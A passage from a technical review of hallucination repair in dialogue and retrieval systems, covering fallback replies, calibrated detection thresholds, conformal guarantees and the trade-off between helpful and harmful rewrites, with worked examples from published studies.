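The remaining option is a fallback reply. Bondarenko and colleagues replaced the ensemble's output with "I don't have an answer" whenever a question came with no passages, which was true of every unanswerable question in the competition. This rule probably accounts for most of the ensemble's overall lead over GLM-4.6, since the ensemble barely beat that model on answerable questions and did worse on vague ones. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes a system that came 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 in the two tasks that scored generated answers. The team attributes these results mainly to not handling unanswerable questions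 explicitly.

In real use, the system has to determine whether the passages answer the question, but the fallback is still useful. The Korean financial chatbot that Cho and colleagues studied often answered questions when its documents lacked the necessary information, so no revision could have turned those replies into good answers.

Fallback replies need to be counted carefully, because correcting unfaithful replies and withholding them can both raise measured accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are unfaithful. If the system corrects 10 of them, 90% of its replies are faithful. If it instead replaces 10 of them with "I don't know", 80 of the remaining 90 answers are faithful, or 89%. The percentages are almost equal, but users get ten fewer answers in the second case. The dialogue fact score has the same problem, because it leaves out refusals that contain no checkable claims.

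A fallback can replace just the unsupported part of a reply. If a user asks when the Forth Bridge opened and what a ticket costs, the system can give the year and say that its source has no prices, much as the edited wizard does in FaithDial. A claim-by-claim check makes this possible by showing which parts of the draft to keep. A partial answer like this would suit the cases that KG-Guard can't resolve in five rounds, where the system currently returns an answer that its own detector still rejects.

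## Setting the threshold that selects responses for repair

A system that repairs only some of its responses needs a rule for choosing them. REM's rule is a single comparison. It takes the DAE faithfulness score of the draft $\hat{u}$ against the source $k$ and returns

$$\tilde{u}=\begin{cases}\text{REM}(k,\hat{u}) & \text{if } \text{score}(k,\hat{u})<\tau\\ \hat{u} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

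With $\tau=0$, REM repairs nothing, because no score is below 0. With $\tau=1$, it rewrites in effect every draft, since it skips only those that score exactly 1. Jang and colleagues say they filter drafts for efficiency. They don't use the filter during training, so a developer can change $\tau$ without retraining the rewriter.

### The choice of 0.5

Jang and colleagues chose the threshold by hand. They describe a high threshold as a way to enforce a strict standard of faithfulness, and a low one as a way to rewrite only the "fatal cases". They chose 0.5 as a suitable value for all three of their datasets, and used 1.0 when they wanted to rewrite every response.

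The choice of threshold is based on a plot of the DAE score after repair, so the same metric is used to select drafts and to evaluate the repairs. If DAE wrongly gives a faithful draft a score of 0.4, and REM replaces it with a supported sentence that ignores the user's question, the plot shows an improvement.

If the only goal were a high average DAE score, the best threshold would be fairly easy to predict. Suppose rewrites score $m$ on average, whatever the draft scored. Rewriting a draft that scores below $m$ then raises the average, and rewriting one above $m$ lowers it, so the best threshold is $m$. When the large version of REM rewrote every draft, the averages were 0.84 on FoCus, 0.77 on Wizard of Wikipedia and 0.43 on CMU-DoG. The best thresholds by this measure would be near those values, which makes 0.5 a compromise that suits CMU-DoG best. (The assumption is rough, since better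 drafts probably lead to better rewrites.)

Judging by their average scores, the same threshold also selects a small minority of BART's drafts on Wizard of Wikipedia but most of them on CMU-DoG.

### From scores to probabilities

A DAE score is an average over grammatical links, so a reply that scores 0.5 could have a 20% or a 90% chance of being unfaithful, depending on the dataset. Calibration, the final step in HALT-RAG, converts a score into a probability that matches observed frequencies.

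There are two common ways to do this, and both need replies that people have labeled. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores $s$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{As+B}}$$

where the labeled replies determine $A$ and $B$. Isotonic regression drops the S shape and fits any curve that never goes down as the score goes up. It's more flexible but generally needs more data. Goswami and Kurra use isotonic regression for dialogue in HALT-RAG. They split the data into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so that the calibration doesn't rely on scores for replies the classifier has already seen.

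*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes how to convert a calibrated probability into a threshold on the original faithfulness score. The developer chooses the highest acceptable risk and uses the calibrated probabilities to find the corresponding score. If that risk is 30%, for example, and replies with a DAE score of 0.62 are unfaithful 30% of the time, then $\tau$ should be 0.62. Jang and colleagues could have set REM's threshold this way with a sample of labeled drafts.

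Many calibrated detectors, including HALT-RAG, output the probability of *hallucination*, so the system must repair replies that score above the cut-off. Raising this cut-off repairs fewer replies, whereas raising $\tau$ in REM repairs more. A HALT-RAG cut-off of 0.421 is equivalent to repairing replies whose probability of being faithful is below 0.579. A developer who replaced DAE with HALT-RAG without reversing the comparison would rewrite the faithful replies instead of the hallucinated ones.

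### HALT-RAG's cut-off for dialogue

Goswami and Kurra choose the cut-off $t$ with an explicit rule:

$$t^*=\arg\max_t F_1(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{precision}(t)\ge 0.70$$

The threshold is the cut-off with the highest F1 among those where at least 70% of the flagged responses are unfaithful. For dialogue, it is 0.421, with a precision of 70.6% and a recall of 77.6%. The thresholds for summaries and question answering are 0.377 and 0.395.

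All three are below 0.5 because of how F1 is defined. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flagged replies plus the number of unfaithful ones. Flagging one more reply, with probability $p$ of being unfaithful, adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2p$ to the numerator, which raises F1 whenever $p$ is more than half the current F1. HALT-RAG's F1 on dialogue is 0.739, so without the limit on precision the best cut-off would be around 0.37. The limit probably raised it to 0.421.

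Even at a threshold of 0.421, the detector flags some replies that are more likely to be faithful than not. That makes sense when the goal is a benchmark score, but F1 doesn't measure what a rewrite does to a faithful reply, so there is no reason to expect the threshold that maximizes F1 to be the best one for repair.

### The same cut-off where errors are rarer

HALT-RAG's precision of 70.6% also depends on the test set. Goswami and Kurra don't report the share of faithful replies that the detector flags, but their other figures imply it. If half the replies in the test set are unfaithful, then

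$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}=0.776\times\frac{0.294}{0.706}\approx 0.32$$

At this false-alarm rate, a balanced test set would give the reported accuracy of 72.6%. The next table applies the two rates to 1,000 replies.

| Base rate | Unfaithful replies flagged | Faithful replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 388 | 162 | 71% |
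| 10% | 78 | 291 | 21% |
| 4% | 31 | 310 | 9% |

If 10% of replies are unfaithful, only about 21% of the flagged replies are unfaithful, so the system would rewrite nearly four faithful replies for every unfaithful one. This precision is far below the target, which the cut-off does meet on the benchmark.

The calibration also no longer holds when the base rate changes, because a calibrated probability combines the evidence about a particular reply with the base rate in the calibration data. A reply that scores 0.421 on a balanced set has odds of $0.421/0.579\approx 0.73$ of being unfaithful. If only 10% of replies are unfaithful, the prior odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so this reply's odds fall to about 0.08, a probability of 7.5%. To flag only replies with a real probability above 42.1%, the cut-off on the original scale would have to rise to about 0.87.

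This correction assumes that unfaithful replies in the new system look like those in the benchmark, only rarer. If they don't, the developer has to label replies from the new system and calibrate again.

Keeping precision at 70% is hard at this base rate. A detector that catches 60% of unfaithful replies can wrongly flag at most 2.9% of faithful ones. On K-FinHallu, Qwen3-32B caught about 60% of unfaithful replies but wrongly flagged 6% of faithful ones, the lowest false-alarm rate of the judges compared.

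### Abstaining on uncertain cases

A detector doesn't have to classify every reply. When Goswami and Kurra let HALT-RAG abstain on the 10% of dialogue cases where it was least confident, precision rose from 70.6% to 78.3%. F1 fell slightly, from 0.739 to 0.724, which implies that recall dropped from about 78% to 67%. However, a developer could also gain some precision by raising the cut-off.

The idea goes back to Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which derives the best rule for a recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule in a convenient form. Let a wrong verdict cost 1 and an abstention cost $c$, where $c$ is less than 0.5, and let $p$ be the probability that a reply is unfaithful. Then the best policy is:

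- Flag the reply if $p>1-c$.
- Pass it if $p<c$.
- Abstain if $p$ is in between.

The more likely verdict is wrong with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller, so abstaining is worthwhile when that probability exceeds $c$. If $c=0.2$, the detector flags replies with $p$ above 0.8, passes those below 0.2 and abstains on the rest. A reply gets the same verdict at 0.88 as at 0.96, so the probabilities need to be accurate only near the two boundaries.

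*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A detector calibrated on a balanced benchmark produces such errors when only 10% of responses are unfaithful.

A repair system still has to handle the uncertain replies. Goswami and Kurra recommend having a person check low-confidence cases in sensitive applications, but this is too slow for most live chat. A slower, more accurate judge could check them instead. Sending the draft unchanged takes the least computation. In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do roughly this for a different problem, models that refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. Their system changes the first response only when strong evidence conflicts with it. They also set both cut-offs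 separately for each language model, using data they did not use for calibration.

### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

A cut-off that catches 95% of hallucinations in a test sample may catch fewer in use, partly by chance. Conformal prediction methods allow for this by ranking the scores of labeled examples and picking the cut-off from the ranking. Their guarantee holds whatever the distribution of scores. The main condition is exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same mix as the labeled ones.

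Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, applies it to answers from retrieved documents. The aim is to miss at most a share $\alpha$ of hallucinated answers, and the recipe is short:

1. Collect $n$ answers that are known to be hallucinated, and score each one so that higher means more suspicious.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score at position $\lceil (n+1)\alpha\rceil$ as the cut-off, where the brackets mean rounding up.
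4. Flag any new answer that scores at least that much.

With 595 hallucinated answers and $\alpha=0.05$, the cut-off is the 30th lowest score. A new hallucinated answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it lands below the cut-off with probability 30/596, or 5.03%. (That is a hair over the limit. Rounding down instead of up would respect it.)

The guarantee covers only recall, not false alarms, and Sinha's results show how bad false alarms can be. The score combined the answer's similarity to the documents, an entailment model's output and a word-level comparison.

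| Test data | Hallucinated answers flagged (%) | Faithful answers flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| WikiBio | 96.5 | 50.0 |
| RAGTruth | 94.5 | 87.7 |
| HaluEval | 94.5 | 100.0 |

On HaluEval, the method reaches its target recall by flagging every response. The cut-off had to drop from 0.474 on the swapped answers to 0.060 on HaluEval to reach the same recall, so a cut-off set on the easier swapped answers would have been useless on HaluEval. Relaxing the recall target didn't help much. At 81% recall, the detector still flagged 90% of the faithful answers, which is worse than flagging answers at random.

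Sinha also tested an imitation of HALT-RAG, which flagged 57% of faithful answers at 93% recall. GPT-4o-mini, with a simple prompt and no calibration, flagged 7% of faithful answers and 67% of hallucinated ones. If 10% of answers were hallucinated, about half of its flags would be correct. In this comparison, a better score helped far more than a more rigorous way of choosing the threshold.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a related method, conformal risk control, to guarantee a chosen recall for short factual questions. It too calibrates only on hallucinated answers, which require a lot of labeling to collect when errors are rare. At a base rate of 4%, a developer would have to label about 15,000 replies to find 600 unfaithful ones.

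For repair, a limit on false alarms is often more useful than a recall guarantee because it tells the developer in advance how large a share of faithful replies the system may rewrite. The faithful examples needed to set it are also plentiful. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) combines several detectors' scores and calibrates on prompts that don't produce hallucinations. If the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate stays below $\alpha$ with high probability. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses a simpler version without the formal guarantee. On held-out labeled data, it chooses the cut-off that catches the most hallucinations while flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of the good answers. With $\alpha=0.05$, if 10% of replies are unfaithful, a system would rewrite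 about 45 faithful replies in every 1,000 replies.

### Guarantees for individual claims

Conformal methods can also determine which claims to delete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, split each answer into atomic claims, score each claim for support and keep only those that score above a threshold.

The threshold is chosen from the cut-offs of the calibration answers. An answer's cut-off is the lowest score above which all its claims are true. Suppose an answer has true claims that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and a false one that scores 0.6. Its cut-off is 0.6, which removes the false claim along with the true one at 0.4. With 99 calibration answers and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 90th lowest cut-off. A new answer then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering.

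An answer with no claims left also meets this standard, and the method produces many such answers at strict settings. At high targets, every scorer in the study kept only a limited share of the true claims. Two later papers examine the same trade-off in systems that search several times. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers multi-stage searches, and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) covers agents that choose their own searches.

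The guarantee also fails when the new data differ from the calibration data. Chen, Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers fell well below the target. When they put a matching share of false claims in the calibration data, reliability recovered, but many more answers were empty. A threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims also missed its target on another model's answers, most clearly in mathematics. A developer who upgrades the language model behind an assistant should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

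Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over the whole distribution of inputs and does not apply to each input, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A 90% guarantee could mean 98% for questions about when bridges opened and 60% for questions about ticket prices, if people ask the first kind much more often.

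### Deciding whether to accept the repair

A low score suggests the draft is bad, but it doesn't show that the revision is better. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) makes this point about models that revise without new evidence. So it makes sense to check the rewrite too, against a separate threshold. REM returns the rewrite regardless of its score.

One possible check is on how much the revision changed. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *MEDICO*, found that a model asked to correct an answer may also reorder words, change the style or add information that nobody needs. They measure how much of the original $\hat{u}$ survives in the revision $\tilde{u}$:

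$$\text{Prev}(\hat{u},\tilde{u})=\max\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(\hat{u},\tilde{u})}{\text{Length}(\hat{u})},\,0\right)$$

Here Lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Length is the number of characters in the original. An unchanged answer scores 1. Medico rejects a revision if its score is below a minimum $\delta$ or if the detector still finds a hallucination, then tries again, for up to five rounds.

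In one example, the draft answer gives "Subway" instead of "Pizza Hut" as the restaurant chain that Baiada Poultry supplies. The second revision corrects the name but adds that Pizza Hut is an American chain founded in 1958. The detector approves it, but the added text is more than twice as long as the draft, so the preservation score is 0 and Medico rejects it. The third revision changes only the name. It scores about 0.8 by the formula, and Medico accepts it. In another example, Medico rejects a revision that scores about 0.5, so $\delta$ must be between about 0.5 and 0.8.

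This measure counts characters and ignores meaning, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Three edits to replies about the Forth Bridge show what can go wrong:

| Draft | Revision | Preservation | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1890." | "It opened in 1980." | 0.89 | Makes a correct date wrong |
| "Thomas Telford designed it." | "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it." | 0.41 at most | Corrects the names |
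| "It opened in 1890, and they also designed Tower Bridge." | "It opened in 1890." | 0.33 | Removes an unsupported claim |

With $\delta=0.5$, only the harmful edit would pass. A limit on change works best for replacing a short name in a longish answer, and works badly for deletion, the natural repair for an extrinsic hallucination. The limit could instead apply to the parts of the reply that the detector didn't flag, so that a repair can change the faulty claim freely but has to leave the rest alone.

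Only 7.2% of hallucinated answers passed Medico's detector before correction, but 97% to 98% passed after four rounds when the system combined evidence from several sources. The revisions had to satisfy this same detector, so some of the improvement may not be real. Zhao and colleagues also corrected only hallucinated answers, reasoning that right answers don't need correction. A live system will sometimes send right answers to repair by mistake, and the experiment doesn't test what happens to them. If no revision passes within five rounds, Medico's published algorithm returns the last one anyway, whereas CounterRefine keeps the draft when a revision fails its checks.

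Another approach is to keep a revision only if it scores strictly higher than the draft. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) does this for solutions to math problems, which are used as training data. A language model scores each solution from 0 to 1. Solutions below 0.4 are revised until they reach 0.6 or have gone through five rounds. The gap between 0.4 and 0.6 is sensible because a small scoring error might be enough to lift a solution just above 0.4.

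Requiring only a strictly higher score is a weak test when scores are noisy. Suppose five revisions are all as good as the draft, and the scores differ only by random error. Each of the six texts is equally likely to get the top score, so there is a 5 in 6 chance that at least one revision scores higher than the draft. The chance is higher if the system selected the draft for its low score. Requiring an improvement of, say, 0.1 or 0.2 would prevent many of these pointless replacements, as would scoring the revision with a different detector.

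Checking revisions with a different detector from the one that flagged the responses is also the best protection against false alarms, because a detector that wrongly rejects a correct claim will tend to approve a revision that removes it. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of a system that revises answers until its verifier no longer flags any claims. Between 96.2% and 98.8% of final answers contained no flagged claims. But in 15 of 160 audited cases, the verifier had rejected a correct claim and the system had rewritten it into an error. In 11 others, the claim was medically defensible but absent from the guidelines, and the system typically weakened it until the verifier accepted it.

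## How the threshold changes quality and harm

A higher threshold sends more responses to repair, both unfaithful and faithful. Whether that helps depends on how many of each it adds, and on how often rewriting fixes the unfaithful ones and spoils the faithful ones.

### Four outcomes

Suppose people label every response good or bad, once before repair and once after it. "Good" means faithful for now. Each response then has one of four outcomes:

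| Before repair | After repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Preserved |
| Good | Bad | Harmful flip |
| Bad | Good | Helpful flip |
| Bad | Bad | Persistent error |

Only the flips change the share of good responses. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* writes the net gain as

$$\Delta=(1-a)R-aH$$

where $a$ is the initial accuracy (the share of responses that are good before repair), $R$ is the recovery rate (the share of bad responses that become good) and $H$ is the harm rate (the share of good responses that become bad).

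$R$ applies to bad drafts and $H$ to good ones, so the net effect of a repair step depends on the share of drafts that are good. A step with $R=0.5$ and $H=0.1$ raises accuracy by 14 points if 60% of the drafts are good. If 90% are good, the same step lowers accuracy by 4 points, because good drafts outnumber bad ones nine to one.

### The break-even point

A threshold limits repair to the responses that the detector flags. Let $r$ be the detector's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of good responses it flags. Let $s$ be the chance that repair fixes a flagged bad response and $d$ the chance that it damages a flagged good one. Then $R=rs$ and $H=fd$, so

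$$\Delta=(1-a)\,rs-a\,fd$$

A higher $\tau$ raises both $r$ and $f$, which means more helpful flips and more harmful ones.

The formula treats the two kinds of flip as equally important. A weight $\lambda$ on harm relaxes this:

$$U=(1-a)\,rs-\lambda\,a\,fd$$

With $\lambda=3$, one harmful flip cancels three helpful ones. To a user, an error in a rewrite is no worse than the same error in a draft, so $\lambda=1$ is a natural starting point. A developer might choose a higher value if the interface labels responses as checked, since users would be more likely to trust the new error.

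The same reasoning gives a rule for a single response. If it has probability $p$ of being unfaithful, repair produces a helpful flip with probability $ps$ and a harmful one with probability $(1-p)d$. Repair is worthwhile if $ps>\lambda(1-p)d$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{\lambda d}{s+\lambda d}$$

With $s=0.5$, $d=0.2$ and $\lambda=1$, the break-even probability is $0.2/0.7$, or about 29%. Raising $\lambda$ to 3 raises it to $0.6/1.1$, or about 55%. The best $\tau$ is the score at which a response's probability of being unfaithful equals the break-even probability, and calibration is how to find it.

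The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $s$, so a cautious repair step can be worth using widely even if it rarely succeeds. With Claude, CounterRefine corrected about 11% of wrong answers and spoiled 0.3% of right ones, which puts the break-even probability near 3%.

The rule assumes that $s$ and $d$ are the same at every score, which is probably false. A faithful reply with a low score is often small talk, and a rewriter can easily spoil it by trying to add facts. A very low score may also mean the reply has several errors, which are harder to fix than one. With enough labeled examples, a developer can estimate $s$ and $d$ for each range of scores and apply the rule within each range.

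### A worked example

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 responses are unfaithful, and the repair step has $s=0.5$ and $d=0.2$. At a low $\tau$, the detector has a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. At a high $\tau$, these rise to 0.90 and 0.40.

| | Low $\tau$ | High $\tau$ | Repair everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful responses repaired | 120 | 180 | 200 |
| Faithful responses repaired | 40 | 320 | 800 |
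| Helpful flips | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Harmful flips | 8 | 64 | 160 |
| Net gain, $\lambda=1$ | +52 | +26 | −60 |
| Net gain, $\lambda=3$ | +36 | −102 | −380 |

Without repair, 800 responses are faithful. The low threshold raises that number to 852. Repairing every response lowers it to 740, the worst result, even though it produces the most helpful flips (unfaithful responses that become faithful).

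Precision alone can mislead a developer into choosing the high threshold. About 36% of the responses it flags are unfaithful, which is above the break-even point of 29%, and using it is better than no repair. But of the 340 responses that it flags and the low threshold misses, only 60 (18%) are unfaithful. Repairing those 340 adds 30 helpful flips and 56 harmful ones. A threshold is too high once precision on the extra responses it flags falls below the break-even point, even if overall precision is still above it.

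At a base rate of 4%, which is closer to the rate for a current model given the right passage, the low threshold gains about 12 responses and loses about 10. The high threshold gains 18 and loses 77. With $\lambda=3$, even the low threshold does more harm than good.

### Selective and full repair in dialogue

REM's results include two threshold settings. The table shows average DAE faithfulness scores for drafts from a fine-tuned BART, for rewrites of the drafts that score below 0.5, and for rewrites of all the drafts.

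| Dataset | No repair | $\tau=0.5$, base REM | $\tau=1$, large REM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| FoCus | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CMU-DoG | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, where most drafts already scored well, selective repair helped slightly, but full repair made the replies worse. On the other two datasets, where the drafts were poor, full repair did not lower the average score.

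The comparison is only suggestive because the two settings use different model sizes, but size probably doesn't explain the difference. When Jang and colleagues had both sizes rewrite every reply in a set with planted errors, both averaged 0.75 on Wizard of Wikipedia. On FoCus, the large model scored 0.84 at both $\tau=0.5$ and $\tau=1$.

If size made no difference, the whole fall from 0.87 to 0.77 would come from rewriting drafts that scored 0.5 or more. Rewriting the drafts below 0.5 would have raised the dataset average by 0.03, and rewriting the others would have lowered it by 0.10.

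Full repair improved some other measures. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it raised entity coverage from 14.6% to 20.8%, so the replies used more of the expected names even as their DAE score fell. On FoCus, where DAE stayed at 0.84, the large model's word overlap with the human replies rose from 34.6 to 46.6. Many FoCus drafts were garbled, and full repair may have fixed some that had scored above 0.5. Average DAE scores also don't show how many replies changed between faithful and unfaithful. A fall of 0.10 could mean that a few replies became badly unfaithful or that many picked up an unsupported phrase.

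A second comparison comes from Neural Path Hunter, which replaces individual names. Without its critic, it replaces every name, and all three dialogue systems score worse on FeQA than with no repair. The full results below also include BLEU, which, like ROUGE-L, measures word overlap with the human reply.

| System and measure | No repair | Flagged names replaced | Every name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
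| GPT-2, FeQA | 26.54 | 28.98 | 18.23 |
| AdapterBot, FeQA | 23.11 | 27.21 | 16.21 |
| GPT2-KE, FeQA | 19.54 | 26.21 | 15.89 |
| GPT-2, BLEU | 11.79 | 11.29 | 6.49 |
| GPT-2, replies flagged by the critic (%) | 19.04 | 11.72 | 19.65 |

Full replacement also nearly halves GPT-2's word overlap with the human replies and slightly increases the number of replies the critic flags.

The retriever's accuracy helps explain the damage. In a test that hid the names in human replies, it ranked the right name first 73% of the time. So when the system blanks out a correct name, there is roughly a 27% chance that it fills in a different one. If it blanks out two correct names in a reply, the chance that at least one changes is about 47%, assuming the two are independent. A different name from the graph isn't always false, but with a damage rate anywhere near that, false alarms need to be rare.

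### Revision without new evidence

The best counts of flips come from other tasks. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then reconsider their answers with no source, search or outside feedback. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from some correlations). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

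The next table shows four of these combinations. The break-even column, calculated as $H/(R+H)$ from the published counts, gives the share of initial answers that must be wrong before revising every answer does more good than harm.

| Model and task | Wrong at first (%) | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Break-even (%) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 83 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 35 | +25.5 |
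| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 20 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 8 | +6.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 14 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 6 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 11 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 13 | −1.1 |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate. The smaller one changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because so few of its answers had been correct to begin with. The larger one's accuracy fell, even though it changed only 5.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones.

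Harm also depends on the prompt's wording. In a separate test, 11 models reconsidered the same BoolQ answers under five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least damage, and the more forceful requests to switch added more harmful flips than helpful ones. Rewriting the repair prompt therefore changes $s$ and $d$, so the old threshold may no longer be right.

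The study also trained a gate, a small classifier that decides whether to ask for a revision using only signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer had the right format. The gate did better than both never revising and always revising in 19 of 25 cases on BoolQ, but in only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Many of these leads are tiny. Revising every answer usually did harm on BoolQ, so a gate could prevent more harm there.

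| Model and task | Never revise (%) | Always revise (%) | Gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Corr2Cause | 81.7 | 40.4 | 80.5 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the gate eliminated a gain of almost 28 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder, it prevented a large loss, but the results were still slightly worse than if the answers had been left unchanged. These results are exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tuned and tested on separate data.

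The study defines a weight on harm, $\lambda$, but tests only $\lambda=1$. With Llama 3.1 8B, revising every answer produced 381 helpful flips and 44 harmful ones, while the gate let through 369 helpful flips and 24 harmful ones. Subtracting harmful flips from helpful ones gives the gate an advantage of only 8 answers out of 1,319. If each harmful flip counted three times ($\lambda=3$), the advantage would be 48. The two sets of counts come from separate summaries, so they may not match exactly.

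A repair step in grounded dialogue can consult a source, which should raise $s$ and lower $d$. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) contains a simple model that shows the value of that evidence. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers, and with probability $h$ a model's intended answer shifts to one of the others at random. The paper uses this to describe errors in first attempts, but it also describes a revision made without evidence. A right answer becomes wrong with probability $h$, and a wrong one becomes right with probability $h/(k-1)$. The break-even point is then $(k-1)/k$, which is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 75% for four options. A free-text reply can be wrong in very many ways, so random changes to it would almost never do more good than harm.

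Bilal and colleagues limit the harm in mathematics by voting. A model writes eight solutions, critiques and corrects each one four times, and returns the most common answer. They found that single corrections were noisy, and that voting suppressed isolated cases where a correction turned a right answer wrong. Dialogue replies are harder to vote on because eight good replies may all be worded differently.

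### Finding the errors is only half the job

*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) uses selective escalation to label the sentiment of a news article towards a named person or organization as negative, neutral or positive. A first classifier labels every case, and a second model handles the 10% where the first was least confident. This works like repair with a threshold, except that the result is a label instead of a text.

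On a Slovenian dataset, the selected 10% contained 216 predictions, of which 90 (42%) were wrong. The overall error rate was 20%, so the selection worked. The study compared five ways to revise these 216 predictions. The table shows the four with reported counts, and the last column is calculated from those counts. The fifth, which uses whichever classifier is more confident, lowered the overall score about as much as averaging did.

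| Revision | Errors corrected (of 90) | Correct labels spoiled (of 126) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier replaces the first | 24 | 59 | 64% |
| Average of the two classifiers | 20 | 42 | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B, name hidden | 8 | 17 | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B, name shown | 11 | 9 | 37% |

The last of the four options in the table is the only one with a break-even point below 42% and the only one with a net gain (two labels). The second classifier corrected more than twice as many errors as Gemma but changed over six times as many correct labels to wrong ones. With $\lambda=3$, Gemma would also have a net loss.

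Perfect repair of the selected cases would have added 9.14 points to the F1 score averaged over the three classes, but the best real option added 0.90, with a confidence interval that includes zero. On an English dataset, the selected cases had a similar error rate (45%), yet averaging the two classifiers gave a clear gain. Good detection is therefore not enough to predict whether the repair step will help.

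The 126 correct labels may also have been unusually easy to spoil, because the first classifier was unsure about them and a second model is more likely to disagree on borderline cases. If the faithful dialogue replies that get flagged are also borderline, a damage rate measured on ordinary faithful replies will be too low for them.

Escalating more cases often didn't help. Raising the share from 10% to 20% improved the result in only 7 of 18 comparisons. A complete policy, consisting of the measure of uncertainty, the share of cases to escalate and the way to revise them, was chosen using separate development data. For the Slovenian dataset, the chosen policy escalated 30% of cases to Gemma with the name hidden and gained 1.02 points. The best policy in hindsight, which would have gained 4.15 points, also escalated 30% to Gemma but used a different measure of uncertainty and showed the name.

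Selective repair works far better in *GGC* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). One small language model turns questions about films into database queries, a gate flags the queries that are probably wrong, and a second model corrects them. The researchers tested the system on 31,570 questions.

| Policy | Correct queries (%) | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.23 | 3.4 seconds |
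| Correct everything | 92.34 | 6.8 seconds |
| Correct what the gate flags | 98.33 | 3.7 seconds |

The gate flagged 92.1% of the wrong queries and 0.31% of the correct ones. Selective correction fixed about 85% of the wrong queries and left almost every correct one intact.

Full correction should have fixed at least as many wrong queries, a gain of about 8.3 points, but accuracy rose by only 2.1. The difference of about 6 points suggests that the corrector broke about 2,000 correct queries, or about 7% of all the correct ones. In one published case, the original query for dramas starring Matthias Schoenaerts was correct, but the corrector changed it to a query for films he directed.

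Raising the gate's threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 reduced the share of queries it flagged only from 9.45% to 9.26%, presumably because it gave nearly every query a probability close to 0 or 1. Dialogue detectors separate good and bad replies much less cleanly, so a dialogue system probably has far more responses near the threshold.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding correct queries to the wrong ones in the corrector's training data, which raised final accuracy from 98.27% to as much as 98.80%. The gain came from fixing more of the wrong queries, 88.0% instead of 82.6%. Yang and colleagues suggest that correct examples teach the corrector to leave good queries alone. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the gain in this test, because the system preserved about 99.98% of correct queries with or without the extra examples.

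### A threshold sweep on retrieved documents

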